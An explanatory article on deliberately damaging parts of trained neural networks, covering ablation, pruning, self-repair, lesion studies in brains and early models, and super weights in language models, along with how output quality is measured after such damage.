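# Damaging Pathways in a Trained Neural Network to Force Other Routes, and What It Does to Output

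## What a pathway is and what it means to force another one

A neural network is a computer program that learns a task from examples. It works by multiplying and adding large sets of numbers, and training adjusts those numbers until the output is good enough. After training, researchers can damage the network on purpose by switching off or deleting a part, often one that the output depends on heavily, and then measure the effect. Engineers do much the same thing to make models smaller. Sometimes the output gets much worse, but often it changes less than the importance of the lost part would suggest, because other parts end up doing some of its work.

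A pathway is a set of components through which information passes from input to output for some task. When researchers have mapped a pathway part by part, they call it a circuit. Forcing another pathway means damaging the usual one, so that if the network still performs the task, it must be using other components. The damaged network runs the same arithmetic on different numbers, without choosing a new route. Whether it still produces a usable answer depends on what the remaining components learned in training.

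### How a network completes a sentence

The basic unit of a neural network is the neuron. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a simple function, such as one that turns negative values into zero. Neurons that work side by side form a layer. Training adjusts the weights, which then stay fixed when the network is in use. The neurons' outputs, called activations, vary with the input.

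*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Haiku is a transformer, like most current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a long list of numbers, and updates these lists layer by layer.

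Each layer has two parts. The first is a set of attention heads, which carry information from one position in the text to another. The model predicts the next word at the position of "is", but "Dallas" and "capital" come earlier, so some head must bring their information forward. The second part, the feed-forward layer, then works on each position separately. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes its neurons as pattern detectors. When a neuron's pattern appears, the neuron contributes its own fixed list of numbers, scaled by how strongly it activates.

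Heads and feed-forward layers add their output to the list already there rather than overwriting it. The running sum is the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treat it as a communication channel that does no processing itself. Every layer takes its input from the stream and adds its result back. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) states as a formal proposition that components in different layers communicate only through the stream. In the main model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which has 32 layers, the stream has 4,096 numbers at each position.

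After the last layer, a set of weights converts the stream at "is" into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. If "Austin" has the highest logit, it is the most probable next token.

### Why one network holds many routes

The logits come from a sum, so they can be split up again:

logits = U × (token embedding + all head outputs + all feed-forward outputs)

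Here the embedding is the list of numbers a token starts with, and U is the final set of weights. Multiplying a sum by U gives the same result as multiplying each term by U and then adding. Each component therefore contributes its own amount to the score of "Austin", and removing one head leaves the other terms in the sum.

Layers also feed later ones, which multiplies the routes. If x is the starting list and f and g are two successive layers, the stream holds x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)) after both. If g were purely linear, this would expand to x + f(x) + g(x) + g(f(x)). These four terms correspond to the routes past both layers, through f alone, through g alone, and through f and then g. Deleting f leaves only x and g(x). Each further layer doubles the count, so n layers give 2ⁿ routes, and deleting one layer removes half of them.

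In *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016) tested this idea on image classifiers. They compared a network of 54 residual blocks with VGG, an older design in which each layer receives only the output of the layer before it. Deleting any single layer of VGG reduced its accuracy to chance, while deleting one residual block usually had no noticeable effect. The effect was modest for blocks that also shrank the image. Deleting ten blocks left about one route in a thousand, but the error rate was still only around 20 percent on a task with ten classes, where guessing would give 90 percent.

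The count of routes slightly overstates how independent they are. Layers are not linear, so when f is removed, g receives a different input and produces a different output. Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer and again before the final scores, so removing one large term changes the multiplier on all the others. Only components that do not come after the damage keep exactly the same output. The outputs of later components change, which can help or hurt the final result.

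Nor are parallel routes always substitutes. For the Dallas sentence, Lindsey and colleagues found a two-step route, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, alongside a shortcut that skips the step in the middle. When they suppressed the internal signals for "Dallas", the model named other state capitals. That makes sense, since any shortcut to "Austin" must also start from "Dallas", and routes that share a part fail together. When they replaced the "Texas" signals with "California" signals, the answer became "Sacramento", so the shortcut was not strong enough to hold the original answer. (Their maps come from an approximate copy of the model, and gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The suppression experiments, though, ran on the model itself.)

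Addition is different because its two routes cannot replace each other. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how the same model adds 36 and 59, with one route estimating the sum while another computes its last digit. Damaging the last-digit route would probably leave an answer in the nineties with the wrong last digit.

### Ablation, pruning and dropout

Researchers have several ways to take a part out, and the differences lie in when they do it and whether the part comes back.

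Ablation removes a component's normal contribution while a trained network processes an input. The experimenter replaces the component's output or weights with zeros, an average, or the value the component takes on unrelated text. Undoing the replacement restores the original network.

Pruning permanently removes parts of a model, usually to make it smaller and reduce the compute it needs, and often involves repairing what remains. *From Observation to Intervention* (Engmann, Adriano and Giese, 2026) describes the now-standard procedure for one class of models: rank the parts by some measure of use, remove the lowest-ranked, then train the rest further to recover what the model lost.

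Dropout randomly removes units during training. *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (Hinton, Srivastava and colleagues, 2012) introduced a version in which each hidden unit had a 50 percent chance of being absent, drawn anew for each training example. A unit therefore could not depend on any particular other unit being present. At test time all units were present, and the researchers halved their outgoing weights because twice as many were active. The arithmetic of a missing unit looks the same in dropout and ablation, but dropout gives the weights many chances to adapt to missing units, while ablation may create a gap that never occurred in training.

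### A worked example

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the two-step route adds 3 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1, while "Houston" has a logit of 2. An experimenter then ablates the two-step route. The table treats the two cities as the only candidates. Loss is the usual training measure, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right token, so lower is better.

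| State of the network | "Austin" | "Houston" | Margin | Probability of "Austin" | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 4 | 2 | 2 | 88% | 0.13 |
| Two-step route removed, shortcut stays at 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 | 27% | 1.31 |
| Two-step route removed, shortcut rises to 2.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 62% | 0.47 |

The network no longer gives the same answer if the shortcut's contribution stays unchanged, but if that contribution rises to 2.5, the network still gives the answer with a quarter of its former margin.

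*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes a component's direct effect from its total effect. The direct effect is what the component adds to the output score without passing through later components, which is 3 here. The total effect is the whole change in the score once later components have responded to the ablation. Here the score falls from 4 to 2.5, so the total effect is 1.5. An experimenter who looked only at the total effect would judge the two-step route to be half as important as its direct effect indicates.

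The rise from 1 to 2.5 could happen without anything switching on. Suppose the shortcut always contributed 2.5, and a later neuron subtracted half of whatever the two-step route contributed. The intact score is still 3 + 2.5 − 1.5 = 4. Removing the two-step route also removes the subtraction, leaving 2.5. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that what looks like repair in language models is ablation removing an opposing effect of this kind that was already present. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) instead describe dormant backups in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, components that matter little in the intact model and much more once others are gone. Both descriptions predict the same 2.5, so the output score alone cannot show which is right.

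### Three events that share the name of rerouting

The worked example shows self-repair, in which later components offset an ablation in the same pass through the network, with every weight unchanged. The offset disappears when the ablated part is restored. It is usually incomplete; McGrath and colleagues estimated that later layers restored about 70 percent of the lost logit where the effect was strongest. This definition requires only an offset, whether or not some part switched on, so it covers both the older account and that of Ahmad and colleagues.

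Relearning requires further training, which changes the weights and restores a function that the damage destroyed, perhaps in other components or in what is left of the old ones. A pruned model's good score after such training is therefore not evidence that a spare route existed at the time of pruning, since the training may have built one.

The remaining case arises only in mixture-of-experts models, where "route" is literal. Such a model replaces the single feed-forward layer with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that scores them for each token. Only the few experts with the highest scores run, and the layer adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores. If one of these experts is blocked, the expert with the next-highest score runs instead.

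*Depth-Aware Sensitivity Analysis of Mixture-of-Experts Models via Magnitude-Based Expert Masking* (Sharma, Godbole and Shrivastava, 2026) did this in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has 256 experts in each of its 40 layers and runs eight per layer for each token. Sharma and colleagues left every expert's weights unchanged but forced the scores of chosen experts so low that the router always sent tokens to other experts instead. Engmann and colleagues also removed experts, but they replaced an expert's output with zero after the router had selected it, so no other expert took its place.

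A model can use different experts and still produce a similar result. *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs* (2026) examines models made by merging the weights of others, which shifts the router's choices. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of numbers that point the same way and 0 for unrelated ones. Even the closest match between a dropped expert and a newly selected one averaged below 0.1, but the combined outputs of the old and new selections had similarities between 0.90 and 0.98. This is good evidence of overlap at the level of the whole layer, though a similar direction does not guarantee a similar size or the same final text.

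### What "output quality" can mean

Whether a network "still works" after damage depends on the measure, and common measures can give conflicting results. In the worked example, accuracy is perfect before and after the repair, but the loss has nearly quadrupled, so accuracy alone would show no damage.

Loss is sensitive to small shifts in probability, but researchers usually report it as an average. Engmann and colleagues removed seven of the eight active experts at a single layer of OLMoE, a small open model. At the early and middle layers they tested, the mean loss rose by less than 0.083, which corresponds to a fall of at most about 8 percent in the typical probability of the right token. At the last layer it rose by 0.431, which corresponds to a fall of about 35 percent. A small average can hide severe damage on a few tokens, and one wrong token may be enough to spoil a calculation or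 a piece of code.

When a damaged model still gives the right answer, the margin between that answer and a rival shows how close the model came to losing it. Researchers use this measure for tasks with two obvious candidates. Gong and colleagues worked with the sentence "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", which the model should complete with "Mary" rather than "John". In GPT-2 small, an early language model, the margin was 2.57, and removing the three heads that mainly write the correct name changed it by only 0.28. The margin ignores every other token in the vocabulary, so both names could become less likely relative to some irrelevant word while the gap between them stayed the same.

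Task accuracy is the easiest measure to understand, but its sensitivity to damage varies widely between tests. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026), randomly removing 10 percent of the neurons in the experts lowered one model's score on WinoGrande, a two-choice test of what a pronoun refers to, from 74.66 to 74.54 percent. Across the models and tasks in the same experiment, removal on that scale lowered scores by up to 15.86 points. A test whose scores barely change under any damage is little help in determining whether another pathway took over.

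A very high starting probability can also hide damage. *What MoE Routing Controls* (2026) compared removing one expert that the router had selected for a concept with removing an unrelated expert. It measured the probability of words belonging to the concept and of the expected answer, and found no reliable drop specific to the selected expert. The model may have compensated, but for one concept, clock times, the starting probability was already 99.98 percent, which left very little room to see a fall.

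Free text and images often have no single right answer, so researchers score them using human judges, another model, or a formula that compares the damaged network's output with the original's. Sharma and colleagues had their model translate computer code, then checked whether the results were valid code and whether they resembled the intact model's output. When they blocked 40 percent of the experts in every layer, 83 of 100 outputs were still syntactically valid, but only 55 matched or closely resembled the intact model's. When they confined the blocking to the last ten layers, the figures were 95 and 80. Reading a sample by hand, the researchers found that some of the apparent failures were acceptable rewrites, so resemblance to the original sometimes understates quality. The syntax check overstates it, since valid code can do the wrong thing.

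Sharma and colleagues also found that the heavily masked model's output drifted further from the task when it could write up to 5,000 tokens than when it was limited to 1,200. When a model generates text freely, each token becomes part of the input for the next, so early errors contribute to later ones. Loss on a fixed text doesn't measure this effect, because the model always receives the correct preceding text.

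## Lesion studies in brains and early artificial networks

Physicians and physiologists studied damaged brains long before anyone ablated an artificial network. They call the damage a lesion, and researchers who apply their methods to networks use the same word. Brain researchers disputed whether the effect of a lesion depends on its location or its size, and the same dispute later arose over networks.

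### Place and amount

In 1861 the French physician Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had understood speech but could say little except "tan". Broca found damage in the left frontal lobe, and later found similar damage in other patients with a similar loss. His cases became the classic evidence for localisation, the view that a given function depends on a given place in the brain.

The American psychologist Karl Lashley tested localisation in rats. He trained them on a task, removed part of the cortex (the brain's outer layer) and measured what they could still do. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) quotes results from 1930, some of which support localisation and some of which count against it. Rats lost the habit of telling bright from dark only when the lesion hit the visual area of the cortex, but a lesion of the same size anywhere in the cortex made them lose a maze they had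 learned. Rats had serious trouble with a complex maze once the lesion covered more than 15 percent of the cortex, though they could still run a simpler maze after losing as much as 50 percent.

Lashley used the term mass action for the link between the amount of tissue removed and the loss of efficiency. W. W. Norton's *Memory and the Equipotentiality Debate* explains that mass action limits equipotentiality, the capacity of remaining tissue to do the work of lost tissue, because a larger lesion leaves less tissue to substitute. Lashley did not apply mass action to every function. In *Studies of Cerebral Function in Learning*, he and Wiley wrote that some abilities depend entirely on one area, while others decline with the extent of the injury.

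The maze result has another possible explanation. A rat can find its way by sight, smell, touch and memory of its own turns, and each of these abilities could depend on a different part of the brain. A larger lesion may do more harm because it removes more of them. The rat would then have several parallel pathways in the brain for finding its way, rather than tissue that can do any job.

### Recovery after stroke

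People often regain some of the abilities they lost to a stroke. *Rehabilitation of brain damage* relates recovery to how many connections the damaged circuit has lost. After a small loss, the circuit tends to recover by itself. After a major loss, its function is gone permanently, and the patient has to learn another way of doing the task. After an intermediate loss, therapy may rescue the circuit, provided the therapy does not also activate competing circuits that suppress it.

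Finding out which tissue has taken over is harder. Brain scans of people recovering their speech often show activity both around the lesion and in the matching areas on the other side, but an active area may contribute nothing to the recovered ability. A second injury provides better evidence, and Plaut and Shallice (1993) mention such a case in *Deep Dyslexia*. People with deep dyslexia, a reading disorder that follows brain damage, may read "river" as "ocean". Some researchers proposed that these patients read with the right hemisphere, because they resemble people who read with an isolated right hemisphere. But one patient with many of the symptoms lost the ability to read after a second stroke on the left. That patient, at least, seems to have been reading with the surviving part of the left hemisphere, the usual side for reading.

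### What a double dissociation licenses

If a lesion impairs performance on one task but not another, the first task may be more sensitive to damage in general. The psychologist Hans-Lukas Teuber therefore looked for a second patient, with a lesion elsewhere, who showed the reverse pattern. He called the combination a double dissociation.

Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, gives a well-known example from reading. Patient KT read every regular word and every made-up word correctly, but only 47 percent of irregular words. Patient WB read 90 percent of real words but could not read even the simplest made-up ones. A natural explanation is that reading uses one component for spelling rules and another for whole words, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

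Davies argues that this is an inference to the best explanation, not a proof. It also rests on what neuropsychologists call the subtractivity assumption, which holds that damage can remove or impair components of the mind but cannot add new ones. A network with fixed weights meets this assumption exactly, but retraining the network may violate it.

Even without new components, a double dissociation can arise in other ways. Suppose two tasks use the same tissue, and performance on task A falls steadily with damage, while performance on task B holds up until half the tissue is gone and then collapses. A lightly damaged patient will do better on B than on A, and a heavily damaged one will do the reverse, but the lightly damaged patient will still do better than the heavily damaged one on both tasks. Researchers can rule out this explanation by requiring each patient to do better than the other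 on one task. KT and WB seem to meet this requirement, since KT read made-up words far better than WB, and WB read real words far better than KT read irregular ones.

In work by David Plaut that *Commentary on Thomas* summarises, an artificial network learned concrete and abstract words with the same units and connections. Concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the loops that refine a meaning, while abstract words relied more on the connections leading forward from the letters. Damage to the loops hurt concrete words more, and damage to the forward connections hurt abstract words more, although neither kind of word had its own module. Bullinaria maintains that damage to a fully distributed network produces only single dissociations, once the network is large enough and the experimenter controls for how common and how regular the items are. He considers his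 disagreement with Plaut mostly one of terminology, which seems fair because Plaut's two sets of connections are specialised without being separate modules.

Double dissociations may also arise by chance. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* describes apparent ones in a network with a single route and attributes them to the tails of a bell curve. Anyone who damages a network often enough and reports only the most striking cases will find some.

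If a brain or network can still perform a task after a lesion, it has at least one working pathway for that task that does not need the lost part. This does not show whether the intact brain or network already used that pathway or rerouted to it after the damage.

### A damaged reading network

In 1991 Geoffrey Hinton and Tim Shallice trained a small network to turn the letters of a word into its meaning, and then damaged it. As Plaut and Shallice describe it, the network knew 40 words of three or four letters and represented each meaning as a set of features chosen from 68, such as "soft" or "found on farms". A direct pathway ran from 28 letter units through 40 intermediate units to the meaning units. A clean-up pathway ran from the meaning units to 60 more units and back, and gradually pulled a rough pattern towards the exact meaning of a known word.

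The researchers removed units or connections, or added noise to the weights. They counted the output as a response only if it was close to the meaning of one word and clearly further from all others. For "cat", the damaged network might produce "cot", which looks similar, "dog", which has a related meaning, or "rat", which is similar in both ways. Almost every type of lesion produced all three kinds of error more often than expected by chance. People with deep dyslexia also make both visual and semantic errors, and earlier accounts could not easily explain the combination without assuming several separate injuries.

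The location of the damage still had some influence on the errors. Damage near the letter units produced more visual errors, and damage near the meaning units produced more semantic ones, but even damage confined to the clean-up pathway caused visual errors. Words with similar spellings tend to start from similar rough patterns, so the clean-up pathway has to separate "cat" from "cot". When that pathway is damaged, the network sometimes settles on the wrong word.

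The two pathways could not fully replace each other. The clean-up pathway receives the letters only through the direct one, so it cannot work alone, but the direct pathway could partly work without the clean-up one. When Hinton and Shallice cut all the connections into the clean-up units, the network still read 40 percent of the words. When it gave no response, the pattern it produced was too rough to count as an answer but still held much of the information. That pattern was closest to the correct category of meaning 91.7 percent of the time, against 20 percent by chance.

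Another lesion, to the connections leading out of the clean-up units, left the network able to read 75 percent of food words but at most 34 percent of words in any other category. In a patient, this might have suggested a separate store for foods. But the same lesion had no such effect in a second network that Hinton and Shallice had trained from different starting weights, so the preserved food words were due to how the first network happened to learn the task.

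### How far relearning spreads

In *Relearning after Damage in Connectionist Networks*, Plaut (1992) damaged a version of this network until it read only about 20 percent of its words. He then retrained it on half the words and tested it on the other half.

| Place of the lesion | Retraining needed to pass 90% on trained words | Untrained words |
|---|---|---|
| Clean-up pathway | Under 20 passes through the words | Rose from 20% to 68% |
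| Between letters and intermediate units | Over 40 passes | No improvement |

Plaut argues that retraining on some words helps others when they need similar weight changes. Words with related meanings need similar clean-up, so repairing one partly repairs the others. After damage near the letter input, however, each word needs its own repair because spelling gives almost no clue to meaning.

Testing untrained words also helps to show what retraining has done. Retraining gave the network no information about what these words meant, so the rise to 68 percent must have drawn on knowledge still in the damaged weights. Where untrained words did not improve, the network may have learned each retrained word anew. Researchers have since retrained much larger language and vision models after damage.

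Plaut compared the results with the recovery of EE, a postal worker who, after a fall, had trouble getting from written words to their meanings. Therapists retrained him on 12 of 24 words containing "-ough", such as "bough". The number he read correctly rose from four to 12 among the trained words and from one to seven among the untrained ones. Other patients have not improved on untrained words, and Plaut suggested that the location of the damage might explain why. He could test this only in the network, so it remains a hypothesis.

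In a network with 100 artificial words, retraining on words with unusual meanings for their category improved performance on other words more than retraining on typical words did. Retraining on typical words even worsened performance on the remaining unusual ones. Plaut compares the words to scattered points. The average of the outliers may lie close to the centre, but the average of the central points is still far from the outliers.

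### Removing layers and units from image networks

Veit and colleagues found Lashley's contrast between place and amount when they deleted residual blocks from image classifiers. The choice of block usually mattered little, but accuracy fell modestly when they deleted ten blocks and severely when they deleted 20.

The lengths of the routes offer an explanation. A route that passes through many blocks is more likely to include a deleted one. If a network has n blocks and an experimenter deletes d of them, the share of routes through exactly x blocks that survives is:

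C(n − d, x) / C(n, x)

Here C(n, x) is the number of ways to choose x blocks out of n. With ten of 54 blocks gone, 34 percent of the five-block routes survive and 10 percent of the ten-block routes, but only about 0.04 percent of the 27-block routes. With 20 gone, 9 percent of the five-block routes and 0.5 percent of the ten-block routes survive. Veit and colleagues found that almost all of the signal that adjusts the weights in training came through routes of five to 17 blocks, which make up 0.45 percent of the total. The routes that mattered most in training were therefore among the most likely to survive.

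This fits the gradual decline but does not prove that surviving routes took over. Veit and colleagues also reordered blocks, which created routes that did not exist during training, and the error again rose smoothly. Some of the tolerance may therefore come from blocks that make small changes and still work reasonably well on unfamiliar input.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, removed individual units from networks. Their first network recognised handwritten digits with 94.6 percent accuracy, using 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of these units lowered accuracy by between 1.4 and 44.5 percentage points, depending on the unit. Removing two together sometimes lowered it by more than the sum of the separate losses. With one such pair removed, the network misread more than half of the sixes, although it had read those same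 images correctly with either unit missing alone.

Meyes and colleagues took this as evidence that the two units held redundant information. That is plausible, but accuracy can show the same pattern when neither unit backs up the other. Suppose the correct digit's score is 3 higher than its nearest rival's, and each unit contributes 2 to that lead. Removing one unit leaves a lead of 1 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −1 and an error. Measuring the lead would help distinguish the two explanations.

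The same researchers also damaged VGG-19, a larger network for classifying photographs. They repeatedly removed filters (groups of weights that detect a visual pattern) from one of its two most important layers, retraining the network after each round. Even with about 80 percent of that layer's filters gone, the network came within four percentage points of its original accuracy, counting an answer as correct if the right label was among its top five. Most of the recovery came in the first pass through the training data. But that data held 1.2 million images covering every category, so this experiment, unlike Plaut's, cannot separate knowledge that survived the damage from knowledge the network relearned.

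### What a deficit says about the damaged part

All these studies face the objection that a function may fail after damage to a part that is not responsible for it. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* makes the point with a neuropsychologist who studies computers that have been hit with a hammer. She correctly finds that video output requires the video card, but still does not know how the computer works.

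Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, ran a version of this experiment on a simulated MOS 6502, a 3,510-transistor chip used in early home computers. They disabled transistors one at a time and checked after each lesion whether the chip could still start the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the rest were necessary for just one game, so a researcher might mistakenly conclude that the chip has transistors specialized for Donkey Kong.

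The transistors in a processor carry out simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that are not specific to any game. If disabling a transistor stops only one game, that game may happen to need an operation that the others do not. Researchers can learn from the lesion that the game needs the transistor, but they will get the wrong idea of what the transistor does if they conclude that it is specific to that game. If disabling a transistor has no effect, another program may still need it.

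Jonas and Kording accept that they could have learned more from lesions with a better task, such as having the chip repeat a single mathematical operation. Artificial networks allow such narrow tests, along with controls that are rarely possible in patients. An experimenter can undo a lesion, make a different one in the same network, and compare each with random damage of the same size. Retraining the network from new starting weights can expose accidents like the preserved food words. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models*, Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) scored damaged language models with a test based on clinical ones. They obtained similar results when they replaced weights with averages instead of zeros, but they still treat a lesion as a stress test rather than a measure of a part's normal function.

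Finer interventions can change the information a part carries instead of removing the part. In the Dallas example, Lindsey and colleagues replaced the "Texas" signals with "California" ones, and the model gave the correct answer for California. This showed what information the signals carried as well as that the answer depended on them, while a lesion could have shown only the dependence. The experiment tested the signals in only one kind of task, so they may have other functions in other tasks.

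## Choosing which pathway to damage and how to damage it

To force a network onto another pathway, researchers must choose which components to damage and what to replace them with. If they measure importance poorly, they may pick components that the task hardly needs. A crude replacement may also cause harm unrelated to the lost function, which makes the network look more dependent on the damaged component than it is.

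### Activation size and gradients

The simplest measure of importance is the size of a component's activation, averaged over examples of the task. Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, applied it to reward models, which score a chatbot's replies to train it to give better ones. In models trained to reward harmless replies, they set the most active 10 percent of neurons to zero, and accuracy on tests of harmlessness fell by 12 points on average. Zeroing random neurons had less effect, as did zeroing the neurons whose activations had changed most during reward training.

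A highly active neuron can still have little influence on the answer. It may respond in the same way to every input, or later layers may make no use of what it adds. The gradient supplies the missing information. It is the rate at which the output changes when the activation changes slightly, and a single backward pass through the network gives it for every neuron at once. Researchers often multiply the two:

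importance = |h × ∂(log p)/∂h|

Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's top prediction. If h is 4 and log p rises by 0.2 for each unit of h, the neuron's importance is 0.8. Setting the neuron to zero would lower log p by roughly that amount.

Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, compared these measures in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. For each of a million prompts, they took the five highest-scoring of the 14,336 neurons in each feed-forward layer, then grouped neurons that often appeared together. They used ablation to test whether any group accounted for at least one layer's contribution to a prediction. They found such a group for 2.72 percent of the test prompts when grouping by activation size, 6.31 percent when using the gradient alone, and 9.94 percent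 when using the product.

As a control, they shuffled neurons between the groups that the product had produced, and the scrambled groups still passed on 2.91 percent. Activation size therefore did no better than the scrambled groups, although these had the advantage of containing neurons that the product had already picked. This is consistent with the result from reward models, because Tanwar and Atanasova removed a tenth of all neurons, which requires much less precision than picking five out of 14,336.

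Li and Janson (2024) point out in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* that gradients describe the effect of small changes, while ablation is a large change. If either of two neurons is enough to drive a later neuron to its maximum, a small change in one has no effect, so both have gradients near zero. Yet removing both would change the output. Gradients can therefore miss parts that have a substitute, which are the most relevant parts when looking for other routes. The same caution applies to related methods such as excitation backpropagation, which traces only positive contributions back through the network.

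### Optimal Brain Damage

Gradients are little help in ranking the weights of a fully trained network, because training drives the gradient of the loss towards zero for every weight. Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, a paper from around 1990, used the curvature instead, which measures how quickly the error starts to climb as a weight moves away from its trained value. If a weight u changes by δ, the error E changes by approximately:

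change in E ≈ g × δ + ½ × h × δ²

In this formula g is the gradient and h the curvature. At the end of training g is about zero, so the first term vanishes. Deleting the weight means changing it by −u, which leaves the quantity that the researchers called saliency:

saliency = ½ × h × u²

In an invented example, one weight has a value of 2 and a curvature of 0.1, so its saliency is ½ × 0.1 × 2² = 0.2. Another has a value of 0.5 and a curvature of 4, so its saliency is ½ × 4 × 0.5² = 0.5. Deleting the smaller weight would do two and a half times as much harm as deleting the larger one.

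Le Cun and colleagues tested the formula on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 adjustable weights. Deleting the weights with the lowest saliency first raised the error much less than deleting the smallest weights first, and random deletion raised it so much that its curve would not fit on the same chart. The formula predicted the damage well up to about 800 deletions, or 30 percent of the weights. Beyond that, the true error rose above the prediction.

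One reason is that the method adds up saliencies as if deleting one weight never changed the effect of deleting another. Suppose two weights do the same job, and the error is ½ × (u₁ + u₂ − 2)². With both weights at 1, the error is zero. Deleting either one alone raises it to 0.5, so the method predicts an error of 1 for deleting both. The actual error is 2, because deleting both removes a weight and its backup together.

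A later paper, *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, presented a successor called Optimal Brain Surgeon, which keeps the terms for pairs of weights and adjusts the remaining weights to compensate for each deletion. But the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of weights. The digit network had about 6.5 million terms, and a language model has far too many to calculate. The paper also warned that deleting the smallest weights often removes the wrong ones, since small weights can be necessary for a low error.

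Both methods are designed to find weights that can be deleted with little harm to the network. An experimenter who wants to damage the busiest pathway would start with the weights ranked most important, where the estimates are least reliable. Deleting an important weight tends to be a large change, and the formula omits the terms that matter most for large changes.

### Removing one part at a time

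An experimenter can avoid estimates by ablating one component, measuring the result, and restoring the component before moving on to the next. This takes one full evaluation per component, which is practical for a few hundred attention heads but not for billions of weights.

In *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019) removed attention heads one at a time from a model that translated English into French. The half of the model that read the English sentence had 96 heads. Removing a head made a statistically significant difference to translation quality in only eight cases, and in four of those the translations got better. The researchers measured quality with BLEU, a score out of 100 for overlap with human translations. The intact model scored 36.05.

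They then kept only the best head in a layer and removed the other 15. This had little effect in most layers, but in the last of the layers that connect the English sentence to the French one, it lowered the model's score by more than 13 BLEU points. Testing heads one at a time could not have shown how much the model depends on having several heads in that layer.

Michel and colleagues removed heads cumulatively from across a whole translation model, and could take out 20 percent before the translations became noticeably worse. For BERT, an early Google language model, they could take out 40 percent. Performance dropped sharply after that. They ranked the heads with a gradient score, which worked better than ranking them by the effect of removing each head alone. This may be because the gradient score adds up the size of a head's effect on each sentence, whereas removing a head that helps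 some sentences and harms others can leave the score for the whole test set unchanged.

### How unevenly networks rely on their parts

An experimenter can test every combination of components if the group is small enough. Shilov and colleagues did this for six neurons that help Llama-3.1-8B follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction is "essential", but without the six neurons it is "crucial".

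The researchers measured the damage as KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of next-token probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. Removing all six neurons from the otherwise intact model produced a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons left most predictions nearly unchanged. To compare the six neurons with one another, they ablated almost all the other feed-forward neurons in the same six layers and then removed the six in every possible combination.

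| Removed from the "an" group | Mean divergence from the normal output |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.06 |
| Any one neuron | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest neuron and one particular partner | 0.65 |
| Those two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

Even the strongest neuron was dispensable as long as the others remained. In a different group, whose seven neurons help the model copy names from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. Because the researchers had already ablated the other neurons in those layers, this figure shows how much the group depends on that neuron. Removing it from the intact model might do less damage, since other neurons in those layers could still contribute.

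In the most extreme case of uneven reliance, a network depends heavily on a single weight. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) compares setting one weight in Llama-7B to zero with deleting the 7,000 largest other weights. Perplexity in the table is *e* raised to the average loss. A model with a perplexity of 6 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among six equally likely tokens.

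| Llama-7B | Average accuracy on seven tests | Perplexity on Wikipedia text |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| 7,000 large weights deleted | 69.2% | 6.08 |
| One super weight deleted | 35.1% | 1,211 |

The weight is in an early feed-forward layer, where it multiplies an already large input to produce an enormous activation. The residual stream carries this activation through all the later layers at the same size and position, whatever the prompt. Deleting the weight shrinks the activation by 75 percent and makes common words and punctuation much more probable. After "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gives "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent, while the damaged model's top prediction is "the", at 9 percent. When Yu and colleagues restored the activation without restoring the weight, they recovered about 42 percent of the lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other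 ways.

The same mechanism makes super weights easy to find. Yu and colleagues ran one prompt through the model and looked for a feed-forward layer whose final weight matrix had an extreme value in both its input and its output. The positions of those two values give the row and column of the super weight. Most of the models they examined had no more than three super weights, and the highest count was six.

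Later work supports the finding but limits how far it generalises. *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs* (2025) reports tests on 21 models, including one with 72 billion weights that collapsed abruptly after losing three neurons. Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, reproduced the collapse in five models by deleting the weights that Yu and colleagues had listed. In five other models, they deleted weights chosen by size alone, with no measurable effect. This confirms that size is a poor guide, but it is unclear whether those five models lack super weights or the search missed them.

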